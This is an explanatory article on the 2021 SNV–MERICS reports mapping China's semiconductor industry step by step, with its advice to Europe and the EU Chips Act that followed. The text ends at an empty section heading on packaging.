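# The 2021 SNV–MERICS report on China's semiconductor industry

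## Why the report was written and how it divides the chip industry

*Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context*, by John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans, examines how far China can make its own computer chips and how far it needs other countries to do so. Two German think tanks, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV, now called interface) and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), published it on 30 June 2021. Lee was then a senior analyst at MERICS, and Kleinhans headed SNV's work on technology and geopolitics, according to MERICS's *John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans on China in the global semiconductor industry*. The German Foreign Office funded the project but did not necessarily share the views expressed in the report. The report describes the industry and forecasts its development, while recommendations to European governments came in a second report in December.

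Lee and Kleinhans divide chipmaking into eight production steps. For each step, they judge how strong Chinese firms are, how much those firms depend on foreign suppliers, and how likely they are to catch up within five to ten years.

### What prompted it

In the first half of 2021 carmakers around the world could not get enough chips, and governments began to look closely at where chips came from. The United States had also spent two years showing that a country could use the chip supply as a weapon. In May 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. But Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, could still design chips with American software and have factories outside the United States make them on American machines. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses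 Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), a May 2020 rule closed this gap by extending the licence requirement to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, if the factory used certain US equipment. The department tightened the rule that August and added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the list.

In December 2020, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to its Entity List. Under the rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), officials would presume against granting a licence for anything uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and would decide case by case on everything else.

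European governments were also worried about relying on foreign suppliers. On 5 May 2021 the European Commission updated its industrial strategy. Euronews' *Brussels wants to cut down EU's dependence on key imports* (2021) reported that the analysis behind the update covered 5,200 imported products and found the EU highly dependent on foreign supply for 137, with about half of those imports coming from China. Chips were among the areas of concern, but the EU depended mostly on other countries for them. According to a Commission study quoted by The Stack, it relied on the United States for design tools and on Asia for advanced fabrication, which in 2021 meant Taiwan and South Korea.

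So the reason for a European study was less what Europe bought from China than what the United States might ask Europe to do about China's chip industry. Lee and Kleinhans warn that cutting China out of the industry could be expensive and might fail, and they doubt that European countries would gain as much from it as the United States would. They wanted any discussion of such a step to start from a detailed account of what China could and could not do.

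### How a chip is made

Making a chip takes three processes. In the first, design, engineers work out the circuit on a computer and produce a design file. They have to choose a factory early, because every design follows the rules of one company's process node, one generation of its fabrication technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. A chip designed for the 5 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, cannot be made on Samsung's 5 nm node unless the designers redo most of the design.

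Fabrication, also called the front-end, comes next. In the clean room of a factory known as a fab, machines build the circuits on a thin disc, the wafer, in a process that can take more than 1,000 steps. Some chips on each wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. A fab on a new node loses money until its engineers raise the yield. The last stage is packaging, or the back-end, in which a separate plant slices up the wafer, tests the chips and encloses them.

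A company that does all of this itself, such as Intel, is an integrated manufacturer. More often, a fabless firm such as Apple or Huawei designs the chip and pays a foundry such as TSMC or SMIC to fabricate it.

Five inputs feed these processes, and Lee and Kleinhans treat each as a production step in its own right:

- Design software, or electronic design automation (EDA), is the set of programs with which engineers lay out, simulate and check a chip.
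- Licensed design blocks, known in the trade as IP, are ready-made parts of a design. They range from a USB interface to a complete processor core.
- Chipmaking equipment comes in about 50 types for fabrication alone, and accounts for some 80% of the roughly $20 billion that a leading-edge fab costs.
- Chemicals and materials number up to 400 products, some of them with contamination limits of a few parts per trillion.
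- Wafers are mostly silicon. They have to be extremely pure and flat, since their quality directly affects the yield.

Almost no country carries out all eight steps domestically. In the June report's example, a typical chip is designed in the United States, made in a Taiwanese fab with Dutch machines and Japanese and German chemicals, and packaged in China.

### Chinese policy up to 2021

Lee and Kleinhans think China's leaders have understood their industry's dependence on foreigners since at least 2009. That year, national agencies began the 02 Special Project, which assigned research on chipmaking technology to companies and institutes. Its equipment goals were modest by world standards: domestically made machines for 90 nm production, prototypes for 65 nm, and technical breakthroughs at 45 nm and below. By 2017, officials reported that 16 types of fabrication machine were on the market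 and that TSMC had approved one of them for its 7 nm node.

The current phase of policy dates from 2014, when the State Council, China's highest executive body, issued an outline for the whole industry. The outline created a steering committee under a vice-premier and set targets for most parts of the supply chain. Chinese firms were to mass-produce chips at 32/28 nm by 2015 and at 16/14 nm by 2020. Lee and Kleinhans see less direct intervention than before, with money spread across the industry, whereas earlier plans favoured a few chosen firms. Kim and VerWey (2019), in a staff paper for the US International Trade Commission, instead describe the plan as a strategy to support "national champion" firms. Both readings can be true, since a fund may invest widely and still put its largest sums into a few companies, but they lead to different expectations about waste and competition.

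The Outline also set up the Big Fund, a national investment fund for the chip industry. It is structured as an ordinary private equity partnership, but most of the first phase's capital came from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. This state money is meant to attract other investors. Lee and Kleinhans add that the structure may help China avoid the World Trade Organization's limits on direct subsidies, though the United States named the fund in a 2018 WTO complaint.

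Phase I closed in 2019 after raising RMB 138.7 billion (more than $20 billion). About two thirds went to fabrication, equipment and materials, around 20% to design and around 10% to packaging. Phase II began in October 2019 with registered capital of RMB 204.15 billion (more than $32 billion). State media credited Phase I with attracting five times its own size in other investment, and the government hoped Phase II would do the same. This hope gave rise to a figure of RMB 1 trillion, which foreign news reports sometimes presented as committed Chinese spending, but Lee and Kleinhans found no sign that Beijing had guaranteed the money. By mid-2020, provincial governments had set up 14 funds of their own, worth around RMB 300 billion.

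In 2015 the State Council added Made in China 2025, a plan for upgrading Chinese manufacturing. Its well-known chip targets were for China to meet 40% of its own consumption by 2020 and 70% by 2025.

According to the June report, China behaved as a "fast follower". It accepted that it would trail the leaders for some time, started in less profitable parts of the industry, and learned by staying connected to foreign firms. American controls put that approach in doubt, because it works only if foreign firms keep selling to China. From mid-2020 Beijing responded with tax relief, subsidies and training, and the five-year plan of March 2021 made chips one of seven priority technologies.

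### How self-sufficient China was

Lee and Kleinhans put self-sufficiency in 2020 at just 16%, against the target of 40%. The figure can be rebuilt from IC Insights' *Sales of Logic ICs Account for Largest Share of China's IC Market* (2021), a market research bulletin that they cite. Buyers in China took $143.4 billion worth of chips in 2020, and fabs in China produced about $22.7 billion worth:

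22.7 ÷ 143.4 ≈ 16%

But this counts every fab on Chinese soil, including those of TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Lee and Kleinhans note that domestic firms made "barely a third" of the output, and a third of 16% is about 5%. The bulletin's own numbers are slightly kinder. Companies with headquarters in China produced $8.3 billion, a little over a third:

8.3 ÷ 143.4 ≈ 6%

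Chinese-owned production therefore met 5 to 6% of demand. This figure matters more to a government worried about sanctions, because a foreign owner may have to obey a foreign government.

The measure is rough for two reasons. First, "demand" means purchases by electronics factories in China, and IC Insights estimates that 60% of the chips left the country again inside exported goods. Second, foundries sell their chips to design firms, which resell them for more, so counting production at the foundry's price and the market at the resale price understates the share made in China. Semiconductor Digest (2021), reporting IC Insights' figures, attributes $6.0 billion of the Chinese firms' $8.3 billion in production to foundries. Doubling the foundries' part to allow for the markup would raise the Chinese-owned share to only 10%.

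Analysts did not expect a quick change either. IC Insights forecast that fabs in China, including foreign ones, would supply 19.4% of the market in 2025. In the *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), a later edition of the same market survey, TechInsights expected production of $33.6 billion in a market of $183.0 billion for that year, or about 18%. The official target was 70%, but Lee and Kleinhans observed that Chinese authorities already rarely mentioned it by 2021.

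### Seven headings, nine criteria

The best argument for examining each production step separately is that a single national percentage doesn't show where China's chip industry is weak. Each chapter on a production step follows the same seven headings. Lee and Kleinhans explain what the step does, who dominates its market and how hard it would be for a newcomer to enter profitably. They then review what the Chinese government has tried and how well it has worked, how competitive Chinese firms are, and how likely those firms are to catch up with the world leaders in five to ten years.

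The seventh heading covers why governments should care. It has three dimensions with three criteria each, and a colour-coded matrix rates all eight steps on all nine criteria. The ratings are meant to apply to any country, not just China, so a barrier to entry rated high is high for a German firm too. The text of the chapters describes China's own position.

The criteria are easiest to follow with one step filled in. The last column gives the June report's verdicts on chipmaking equipment.

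| Dimension | Criterion | What it covers | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Revenue capture | Financial return from a dominant market share | Relatively low |
| | Barriers to entry | Difficulty for a new firm | Substantial |
| | Spillover benefits | Gains for other steps and industries | Substantial |
| National security | Espionage risk | Scope for spying or sabotage through this step | None directly |
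| | Military utility | Value to the armed forces | None immediately |
| | Chokepoint | Scope for cutting off a rival | Substantial |
| Resilience | Concentrated point of failure | Risk that one disaster or political decision halts supply | Present, for the most advanced machines |
| | Spillover damage | Harm spreading to other steps and industries | Potentially significant, but slow to appear |
| | Replicability | Prospects for rebuilding the step elsewhere | Poor, unless foreign leaders move in |

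Low returns and competition from incumbents with decades of experience would deter private investors from starting a Chinese equipment maker. Lee and Kleinhans nevertheless expect Beijing to keep funding domestic equipment makers because foreign equipment is a chokepoint. A Chinese fab that buys American machines may lose access to them. If it buys Chinese machines, which in 2021 were far inferior, it gets a lower yield and more idle time, and cannot compete abroad even on older nodes. Competent domestic suppliers would solve both problems. The high barriers to entry that deter companies are part of the reason a government under threat of sanctions would spend the money, because they make foreign suppliers hard to replace.

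Fabs use chemicals and wafers every day but buy machines only when building or upgrading, so an interruption in equipment supply limits future capacity well before it affects current output.

The same reasoning explains what the American controls targeted. In *Mapping China's place in the global semiconductor industry*, Kleinhans and Lee point out that Washington wanted to hold back Chinese chip design, which has obvious military uses, but did not target design directly because design skills are spread across too many countries. It restricted design software and equipment instead, because they come from a few suppliers.

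### How well the method holds up

The matrix helps explain why governments act, but it works less well as a measurement. Its colours stand for four levels (low, moderate, substantial and high), and the report gives no thresholds between them. Lee and Kleinhans call revenue capture low for silicon wafers, a market of about $11 billion a year, and relatively low for equipment, a market of about $69 billion. They may mean profit margins rather than market size, but a reader cannot check. The report is also inconsistent, calling the spillover benefits of packaging "moderate" in the guide to the matrix and "low" in the packaging chapter.

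Adding up the colours would be a mistake because the criteria have no weights and several overlap. A step that few firms can enter is usually also hard to replicate, and often a chokepoint and a point of failure, so one fact can determine the colour of four cells. The ratings also apply to all countries alike, so they don't show who holds a chokepoint. Chinese fabs, for example, relied almost entirely on foreign wafers, but Washington had not used this against them in its dispute with Beijing because no American firm dominated the wafer business.

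The fabrication chapter is narrower than its title, concentrating on logic chips such as processors and AI accelerators, where moving to smaller nodes matters most and China was furthest behind. Memory chips get a few paragraphs, although they made up 30% of the Chinese market in 2020 by IC Insights' count, and Lee and Kleinhans thought China's prospects there were "notably better". The chapter's verdict is therefore too pessimistic if applied to all Chinese fabrication.

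The report treats weights as a matter of priorities and trade-offs, which "are for the reader to decide". That seems right to me as far as it goes, because an economics ministry and a defence ministry have different reasons to care about the same step, and one combined score would hide their disagreement.

It does not help with the missing thresholds, because readers need to know what "low" and "substantial" mean to do the weighing.

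## What the report found at each production step in June 2021

In 2021 China was strongest in design and packaging, the first and last steps of chipmaking, where a new company needs comparatively little capital. It was weakest in leading-edge fabrication and in most of the inputs, where foreign firms had spent decades refining their products together. Lee and Kleinhans expected China to gain ground in every area over the next decade, but to catch up with the leaders in only a few.

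### Design

Design adds about half of a chip's value, more than any other step. American firms took 64% of global sales, Taiwanese firms 18% and Chinese firms 15%. Europe, Japan and South Korea had around 1% each.

Chinese firms had advanced this far in chip design because it needs engineers rather than factories, and because so many of the world's smartphone makers made their phones in China. A few firms, such as HiSilicon, Goodix (fingerprint sensors) and OmniVision (image sensors), were close to the technological frontier. Most sold mid-range or cheaper chips, and there may have been too many firms. In 2019 some 500 Chinese design firms together earned less than 70% of the revenue of the American company Qualcomm.

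Lee and Kleinhans thought design was probably the step where China had the best chance of competing at the frontier within the decade, because of Chinese demand. China already accounted for more than 40% of the world market for electric vehicles, and they expected it to lead in 5G connections by 2023. Rich internet and device companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi were investing in their own chips. American controls had badly hurt HiSilicon, which lost revenue and skilled staff, but other Chinese firms seemed to have taken over most of its business, so Lee and Kleinhans doubted that such measures could hold back the whole sector. I would put less weight on this, because the United States could restrict HiSilicon's successors in the same way. They used the same foreign design software and, for the most advanced chips, needed the same foreign foundries.

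According to the notes to the June report, the 15% covers only fabless firms and companies such as Apple that design chips for their own products. It leaves out every integrated manufacturer, including Europe's three largest chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics. The figure comes from IC Insights' *Chinese Companies Hold Only 5% of Global IC Marketshare* (2021), which also gives shares for all chip companies of 55% for the United States, 6% for Europe and 5% for China.

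The same bulletin shows how much the choice of measure matters. American companies had 64% of fabless sales and 50% of integrated manufacturers' sales. If *f* is the fabless share of the whole market, then

64*f* + 50(1 − *f*) = 55, so *f* ≈ 0.36

China's 15% of fabless sales was thus about 5% of all chip sales, which is nearly everything Chinese companies sold. Europe's 1% of fabless sales made up less than half a percentage point of its 6% share of all chip sales. The inputs are rounded, so *f* is approximate, but Europe's near absence from design clearly results from the definition. Fabless sales are still useful for judging how much business Chinese design firms could bring to Chinese foundries.

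### Design software and design blocks

Chip designers begin with a foundry's process design kit, files that describe the components the foundry can make on a given node and the rules for arranging them. Software vendors adapt their programs to the node, and suppliers of design blocks make sure their blocks work on it. Redesigning a chip for another foundry requires a new kit and versions of the licensed blocks that work with that foundry's process. HiSilicon therefore could not simply take its designs to SMIC when the American rules cut it off from TSMC.

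These ties favour the established software vendors. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor (an American company owned by Germany's Siemens) held about 70% of the world market and 90% of China's. Huada Empyrean was the only Chinese vendor whose tools covered the whole design process, but only for analog chips, which process continuous signals such as sound. Huada estimated in 2018 that 1,500 people in China were developing design software, only 300 of them for Chinese employers. Synopsys alone had around 5,000 engineers doing this work.

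China's success in design did not help its software vendors much. As design firms grew, they could afford foreign tools and had good reason to prefer them, since the three big vendors worked most closely with the leading foundries. Firms with less money often used pirated copies, which took sales from cheaper local products.

A study commissioned by Cadence found that the Chinese vendors planned to offer complete tool sets for advanced nodes by 2025 and could replace American vendors if Washington cut off supply. Cadence had an interest in showing that export controls would only create competitors. Lee and Kleinhans expected wider controls to bring Chinese vendors more business in simpler chips, but thought those vendors were unlikely to supply tools for cutting-edge chips.

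The report is less clear about how well such controls would work. It suggests in one passage that piracy and shell companies could keep American tools widely available in China, but in another it calls the chokepoint very difficult to get around. The two claims are consistent if they apply to different nodes, since an old copy of a program still works for an old node, while a new node requires constant updates from the vendor.

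China had one significant supplier of licensed design blocks, VeriSilicon, which ranked seventh in the world by licence revenue in 2019. The hardest block to replace is the processor architecture, the set of instructions that software uses to run a processor. Nearly all smartphones use the architecture of Arm, a British company, and programmers have to adapt their software before it will run on a different architecture.

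RISC-V is a free architecture, and the foundation behind it is based in Switzerland, which gives users some protection from American export controls. In 2020 Alibaba released a RISC-V processor that it described as the most powerful in the world. Lee and Kleinhans thought China's best prospects were in RISC-V, but considered it nearly impossible for Chinese suppliers to become competitive in most kinds of design block within ten years.

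### Fabrication

SMIC was the only Chinese company with a 14 nm process, but it earned more than 90% of its revenue at 40 nm and above. The second Chinese foundry, Huahong, had not got beyond 28 nm. TSMC earned almost half its revenue at 7 and 5 nm and was about to begin trial production at 3 nm. Estimates often put SMIC at least five years behind TSMC, and TSMC's founder had recently agreed.

Companies outside China had also fallen behind. Almost 30 companies ran leading-edge fabs in 2001, but only TSMC and Samsung still did in 2021. Unlike the others, SMIC could not buy the necessary machines. Lithography machines print the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, and the newest nodes need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and SMIC had failed to get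 one even before the United States put it on the Entity List.

Lee and Kleinhans were most definite about fabrication, the one step where they said Chinese firms had "no prospect of competing on level footing" with the leaders, barring a major technological upset. They called competing on those terms nearly impossible within ten years.

The report is vague about how far SMIC could advance without EUV machines. It describes EUV as necessary below 7 nm in one place and as critical for commercial-scale production below 14 nm in another. The first would leave SMIC room to reach 7 nm with its DUV machines, while the second would more or less keep it at its existing level. SMIC's co-chief executives also gave mixed signals. One said in December 2020 that the company was ready to start mass production at 7 nm by April 2021. In February 2021 the other said that it still needed American licences for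 equipment to expand at mature nodes.

The outlook was much better at those mature nodes. Companies were building 28 fabs in China in 2020, most of them Chinese-owned, and one forecast put planned investment at $160 billion over five to seven years. China was also cheaper. The American industry's trade association estimated that building and running a fab for ten years cost 37–50% more in the United States than in China, and that government support explained 40–70% of the difference. Lee and Kleinhans thought China's share of mature-node fabrication would "almost certainly" keep rising, but they also expected waste like that in Wuhan, where a company called HSMC had promised a 7 nm fab and collapsed amid fraud and embezzlement.

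More fabs in China suited some parts of the Chinese industry better than others. When TSMC announced an expansion of its 28 nm fab in Nanjing in 2021, some Chinese commentators complained that it would squeeze out local foundries. Others welcomed it, because local design firms needed somewhere to have their chips made.

The outlook for memory chips was better because of two companies, YMTC and CXMT, and because memory is simpler to fabricate than logic. YMTC was developing current-generation storage chips, but its yields and market share were still very low.

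### Equipment

Chinese suppliers met less than 8% of the Chinese chip industry's demand for equipment. Lee and Kleinhans take this estimate from *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a 2021 paper by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A former director at China's industry ministry similarly said in mid-2020 that the industry imported 90% of its equipment. Fabs probably depended even more on foreign equipment, because most Chinese machines went to packaging plants and to makers of solar panels and flat screens.

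The Chinese equipment makers were small. Apart from the two largest, Naura and AMEC, none reached $150 million in revenue in 2020, while Applied Materials of the United States had $17.2 billion. In a survey of ten leading Chinese suppliers, only AMEC made products for nodes below 14 nm, although many had products for 28 nm.

China's worst gap was in lithography. Its one notable supplier, SMEE, had reached mass production only at 90 nm and hoped to bring out a 28 nm machine as early as the end of 2021. Even that machine would have been well behind extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML relies on more than 5,000 suppliers for its machines, and a Chinese competitor would have to develop and combine many of the same complex systems.

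A fab cannot make up for inferior machines by being careful, because a chip has to survive so many operations. For each layer, one machine adds a film of material, another prints the pattern, another etches it, and others clean and flatten the surface before the cycle starts again. Suppose that each of 1,000 operations ruins one chip in 10,000. About 90% of the chips will work. If every machine is ten times worse, the yield drops to 37%:

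0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, but 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Using the worse machines for 100 of the operations would cut the yield to about 83%. Real defects are not this regular, but the example shows why a Chinese fab manager would avoid local equipment while foreign machines were available. This is a problem for local equipment makers, who need fabs to use their machines in order to improve them. American controls gave fabs less reason to avoid local equipment. By 2021 Chinese chipmakers were reportedly trying more systematically to buy local, partly under pressure from the authorities, though China also became the world's largest equipment market in 2020, with sales up 39%.

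Lee and Kleinhans expected Chinese suppliers to catch up in certain types of equipment, more likely for packaging than for fabrication. They thought it nearly impossible to replace American machines within the decade across all the dozens of types that a fab needs. They expected a working Chinese EUV machine to be "many years away" unless foreign companies helped.

### Chemicals and wafers

Chemical suppliers are hard to replace. For example, manufacturers tune photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, to a particular production process, so a fab often buys each one from a single company. Three Japanese firms held more than 90% of the market for EUV photoresists. In China, a photoresist from Nata Optoelectronic passed tests for 50 nm processes in 2020. Lee and Kleinhans thought Chinese suppliers would win more of the market for less pure materials, especially in packaging,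 but were unlikely to compete at the cutting edge within ten years.

Further up the supply chain, other countries depended on China for materials. China led the world in refining 14 of the 17 rare earth elements and supplied 80% of the world's tungsten, which chipmakers also need. Lee and Kleinhans thought Beijing was unlikely to exploit this position because of the international reaction it would provoke, but they did not rule it out if relations got worse.

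Four silicon wafer companies, two Japanese, one Taiwanese and one South Korean, were set to control more than 90% of the world market once a planned merger went through. Chinese firms had the technology for modern wafer sizes but lagged in quality and volume. Low prices gave them little advantage because wafers make up only about 5% of a fab's operating costs. According to a 2019 estimate, the state subsidised around 20% of the price when Chinese firms bought wafers, but that discount saves a fab only about 1% of its operating costs, and a slightly lower yield can easily cancel out the saving.

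Lee and Kleinhans expected Chinese makers of silicon wafers to stay with cheaper products and domestic customers for the next five to ten years. They were more hopeful about silicon carbide and gallium nitride, which cope better than silicon with heat, high voltages or high frequencies. The market for these wafers was still small and less concentrated, and China had many customers for them in power electronics and 5G equipment.

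### Packaging

China's share of the global packaging market rose from 5% in 2012 to 20% in 2019, and three of the six largest packaging companies were Chinese. Packaging needs more labour and cheaper machines than fabrication, so the market was easier to enter. But much of the growth came from buying foreign companies. In 2015 the Big Fund helped JCET pay $780 million for a Singaporean firm that was then the fourth-largest packaging company. A year later the fund supported a joint venture that gave another Chinese company, Tongfu, access to more advanced technology from AMD, the American processor maker.

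By 2021, it was becoming harder for Chinese packaging companies to grow by buying into foreign ones. Taiwan had already blocked a Chinese attempt to buy into three of its packaging companies, and Lee and Kleinhans thought politics would prevent much more growth through such deals. Chinese packagers also depended on foreign customers. Tongfu, for example, earned about half its revenue from American companies. Governments worried about tampering might press those customers to use other packagers.

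Advanced packaging was also changing the business. It connects several chips closely inside one package, which improves performance without a smaller node. Some Chinese experts saw it as the best way forward if China lost access to advanced lithography. But it requires more capital and expertise than ordinary packaging, and TSMC was the leader. Lee and Kleinhans judged Chinese firms already competitive, but warned that they could lose ground if they did not keep up with the new techniques.

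### A comparison with CSET's figures

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) had surveyed the same industry for CSET five months earlier in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, mostly with data from 2019, and reached a similar view of China's strengths and weaknesses. They rate China as strong in packaging and raw materials, progressing in design and fabrication, and weak in design software, design blocks, photoresists and most fab equipment. The agreement on equipment is weak evidence, because Lee and Kleinhans rely on another CSET paper by two of the same authors.

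The market shares differ more. Khan and colleagues give China 5% of design and Europe 10%. They evidently include integrated manufacturers, because South Korea, home of Samsung and SK Hynix, gets 19% instead of 1%. They give China 14% of packaging, against 20% in the June report, probably for the same reason. The June figure seems to cover only specialist packaging companies, while CSET's total seems to also include firms such as Intel that package their own chips.

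Lee and Kleinhans tell European readers that China's shares in design, mature-node capacity and packaging were several times Europe's. CSET's numbers support this for packaging, where Europe had 5%, but put Europe ahead of China in design. They cannot be used to check the claim about mature nodes, because they cover fabrication at all nodes and assign sales to the country where a company has its headquarters.

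The table sets out the findings of Lee and Kleinhans as of June 2021.

| Production step | China's position | Main foreign suppliers | Forecast for five to ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 15% of sales, excluding integrated manufacturers | Qualcomm, Nvidia, MediaTek | Best chance of competing at the frontier |
| Design software | About 10% of its home market | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens (Mentor) | Gains in simpler chips if US controls widen; cutting edge unlikely |
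| Design blocks | One significant supplier, VeriSilicon | Arm, Synopsys, Cadence | Openings through RISC-V; competitiveness in most categories nearly impossible |
| Fabrication | SMIC at 14 nm, at least five years behind TSMC; expanding fast at mature nodes | TSMC, Samsung | Parity at the leading edge nearly impossible; growth at mature nodes almost certain |
| Equipment | Under 8% of domestic demand met; lithography at 90 nm | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Catch-up in some types; a full replacement of American machines nearly impossible |
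| Chemicals and materials | Behind in photoresists and other high-purity products; dominant in several minerals | Shin-Etsu, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, BASF, DuPont | Larger share of less pure materials; cutting edge unlikely |
| Wafers | Almost wholly dependent on imports for silicon | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, SK Siltron | Cheaper silicon for domestic customers; better prospects in silicon carbide and gallium nitride |
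| Packaging | 20% of the global market | ASE, Amkor; TSMC and Intel in advanced packaging | Already competitive, but at risk of falling behind in advanced packaging |

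## The advice to Europe of December 2021 and what Europe did with it

The June report closes with a short chapter on Europe that contains warnings but no recommendations. Europe was already well behind China in design, mature-node capacity and packaging, and Lee and Kleinhans thought it could fall further behind and come to depend on Chinese suppliers. European chemical companies were still strong, but they might decline as Europe's solar manufacturers had if Beijing kept investing in their Chinese competitors.

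Lee and Kleinhans also thought the United States would probably press European governments for tighter export restrictions than existing multilateral agreements required. Europe had ASML and, through Siemens, one of the three big vendors of design software. It also had Zeiss and Trumpf, the German companies that supply lenses and lasers for lithography machines. Lee and Kleinhans thought Chinese equipment makers would try to buy such components for their own machines.

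A government that gave in to Washington would risk retaliation from Beijing. Under China's Counter-Sanctions Law of June 2021, the authorities can claim damages from anyone who helps enforce foreign measures they consider discriminatory, or seize their assets. But Lee and Kleinhans thought China would want to stay integrated with the world's chip industry for at least ten years, on terms that increasingly favoured Chinese firms. They told European leaders not to conclude that it was seeking autarky.

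### Nine proposals

In the December report, *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*, Kleinhans and Lee (2021) object that European debate had mostly been about subsidies for fabs. They name three neglected priorities (design, packaging and continuous mapping of the supply chain) and make nine recommendations.

| Priority | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Faster and simpler funding for start-ups, including a chip stream in the European Innovation Council's Accelerator | Small and medium-sized firms were under a quarter of the companies in the EU's previous chip research programme |
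| | Cheaper access to design tools and fabs | Start-ups often depend on universities and research institutes for both |
| | Investment in RISC-V | The architecture is young enough for Europe to become a frontrunner |
| Packaging | Subsidies for packaging plants in Europe | Europe has strong research institutes and equipment makers but little capacity |
| | Partnerships with countries such as Malaysia and Singapore | Costs will keep most packaging in Asia, and Europe's three big chipmakers already have plants in Malaysia |
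| Mapping | A larger EU Observatory of Critical Technologies | One-off studies cannot keep up with the industry |
| | A supply chain working group in the EU's industry alliance for chips | Nobody had settled what companies should tell governments |
| | Use of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council | Europe could share methods and get early notice of American measures against China |
| | Partnerships with like-minded states, including Japan and South Korea | A few countries dominate many production steps |

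The case for design is mainly economic. Design accounts for about 50% of the value added in chipmaking, compared with 24% for fabrication and 6% for packaging. Europe had few companies that might build up a design industry by ordering chips for their own products. It had no large phone makers, and its carmakers had been slow to start designing chips. Kleinhans and Lee worried that Chinese phone and internet companies would use their chip expertise to move into other industries, including cars.

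Investment in packaging is harder to justify because packaging accounts for only 6% of value added. Europe had less than 5% of the world's packaging capacity in 2019, while China and Taiwan together had more than 60%. Kleinhans and Lee argued for investment because they expected advanced packaging to become more profitable, and also on national security grounds.

### Is packaging the easiest place to tamper with a chip?

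Kleinhans and Lee argue that physically altering a chip takes less skill, time and money during packaging than during design or fabrication. The alteration might create a hidden way into a system or a way to switch it off. Attacking software is still much cheaper, but a hardware change is harder to find and lasts longer. They conclude that a new European fab does not remove the danger if its wafers go to China for packaging.

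The comparison is plausible, but the December report offers no confirmed case of tampering at a packaging plant. It mentions two Bloomberg stories, from 2018 and 2021, alleging that server circuit boards made in China carried an extra chip that sent data from American companies and government agencies to China. Kleinhans and Lee acknowledge that the companies denied this and that many experts criticised the reporting. Even if true, the stories would only weakly support the comparison, because they concern circuit boards, which manufacturers assemble from already packaged chips.

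The argument is also limited because software attacks are easy, so a spy has little reason to attack hardware unless the target is valuable and well protected. The risk of hardware attacks is a good reason to package chips for armed forces and government networks in trusted plants, though armed forces also use some ordinary commercial chips. It hardly justifies moving the packaging of every car chip out of China. For those chips, the bigger risk is that deliveries stop.

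Partnerships in Southeast Asia would reduce the risk of interrupted deliveries more than the risk of tampering. According to the June report, moving packaging there is unlikely to settle security concerns about China, because the region has close economic ties with it. The December report recommends Malaysia as a partner but warns that the Malaysian government works with Huawei on cybersecurity.

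### The Chips Act and its 20% target

The European Chips Act took effect in September 2023. Lotito's 2026 review for the European Parliament, *The European Chips Act*, describes the law's three parts: research and design, investment in production, and monitoring with crisis response. Some of the law resembles the December report's advice, but this is not evidence of influence, because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced the law in September 2021 and officials were already preparing it when Kleinhans and Lee wrote.

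The law was also meant to help the EU reach 20% of world chip production by value in 2030. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) found it "very unlikely to be sufficient". The Commission itself forecast a rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030, EUbusiness reported. It had prepared the law in a hurry, without a full impact assessment and without finding out why its 2013 chip strategy had failed. The auditors also warned that the money was going to a few large companies, so one cancelled project could set back the whole sector. The Commission replied that it had already committed 85% of the budget, according to Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors*, but this does not show that the budget is large enough.

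A later evaluation by the Commission found that annual investment in European chipmaking had risen about fivefold. Lotito reports that its modelling projects European capacity to grow 38% by 2030, but world capacity to grow about as fast, which leaves Europe's share at around 8%. To reach a 20% share by then, Europe would have to multiply its current capacity by about three and a half. This is only a rough guide, because the 20% target refers to value rather than capacity. All 27 member states called the target unrealistic in September 2025.

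In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement law. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), it is meant to fill gaps left by the first Act, which concentrated on giant factories and did too little for advanced design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. Kleinhans and Lee had made much the same criticism of the debate in 2021. The proposal went to the Parliament's industry committee, and at the end of October 2026 it was still a bill, which both Parliament and the member states have to agree to.

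### Design: money first, tools later

The Act came closest to the December report's advice in its funding for start-ups. It gave the European Innovation Council's Accelerator €300 million for chip and quantum start-ups, which was used up within two years. By the time of the evaluation, a second scheme had invested €116 million in 31 companies, an average of less than €4 million each. The figures show that start-ups wanted the money, but they don't measure what it achieved, and Lotito points out that the evaluation did not check whether the companies did better than applicants who got nothing.

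Growing chip companies still struggle to raise larger sums. In its proposed *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission concedes that private investors still put too little into these companies, which encourages them to move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers. Euronews, in *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026), reported a further round of support for design start-ups in November.

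Europe was slower to provide cheaper design tools. The Act provided for a cloud-based design platform to guide users from design to prototypes and manufacturing. In a document attached to the new proposal, the Council of the European Union says the platform's ultimate goal is a new generation of European fabless start-ups. But the platform had no users by November 2025, and the Commission expected it to open only in the second half of 2026, almost five years after the December 2021 report.

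In March 2025 the EU also started DARE, a €240 million project to develop RISC-V processors for supercomputers. Bosch, Infineon, NXP and other companies had already founded a joint venture, Quintauris, to promote RISC-V, starting with cars. Kleinhans and Lee had suggested such industry alliances, though again there is no sign that the companies were following their advice.

### Packaging: one large cancellation

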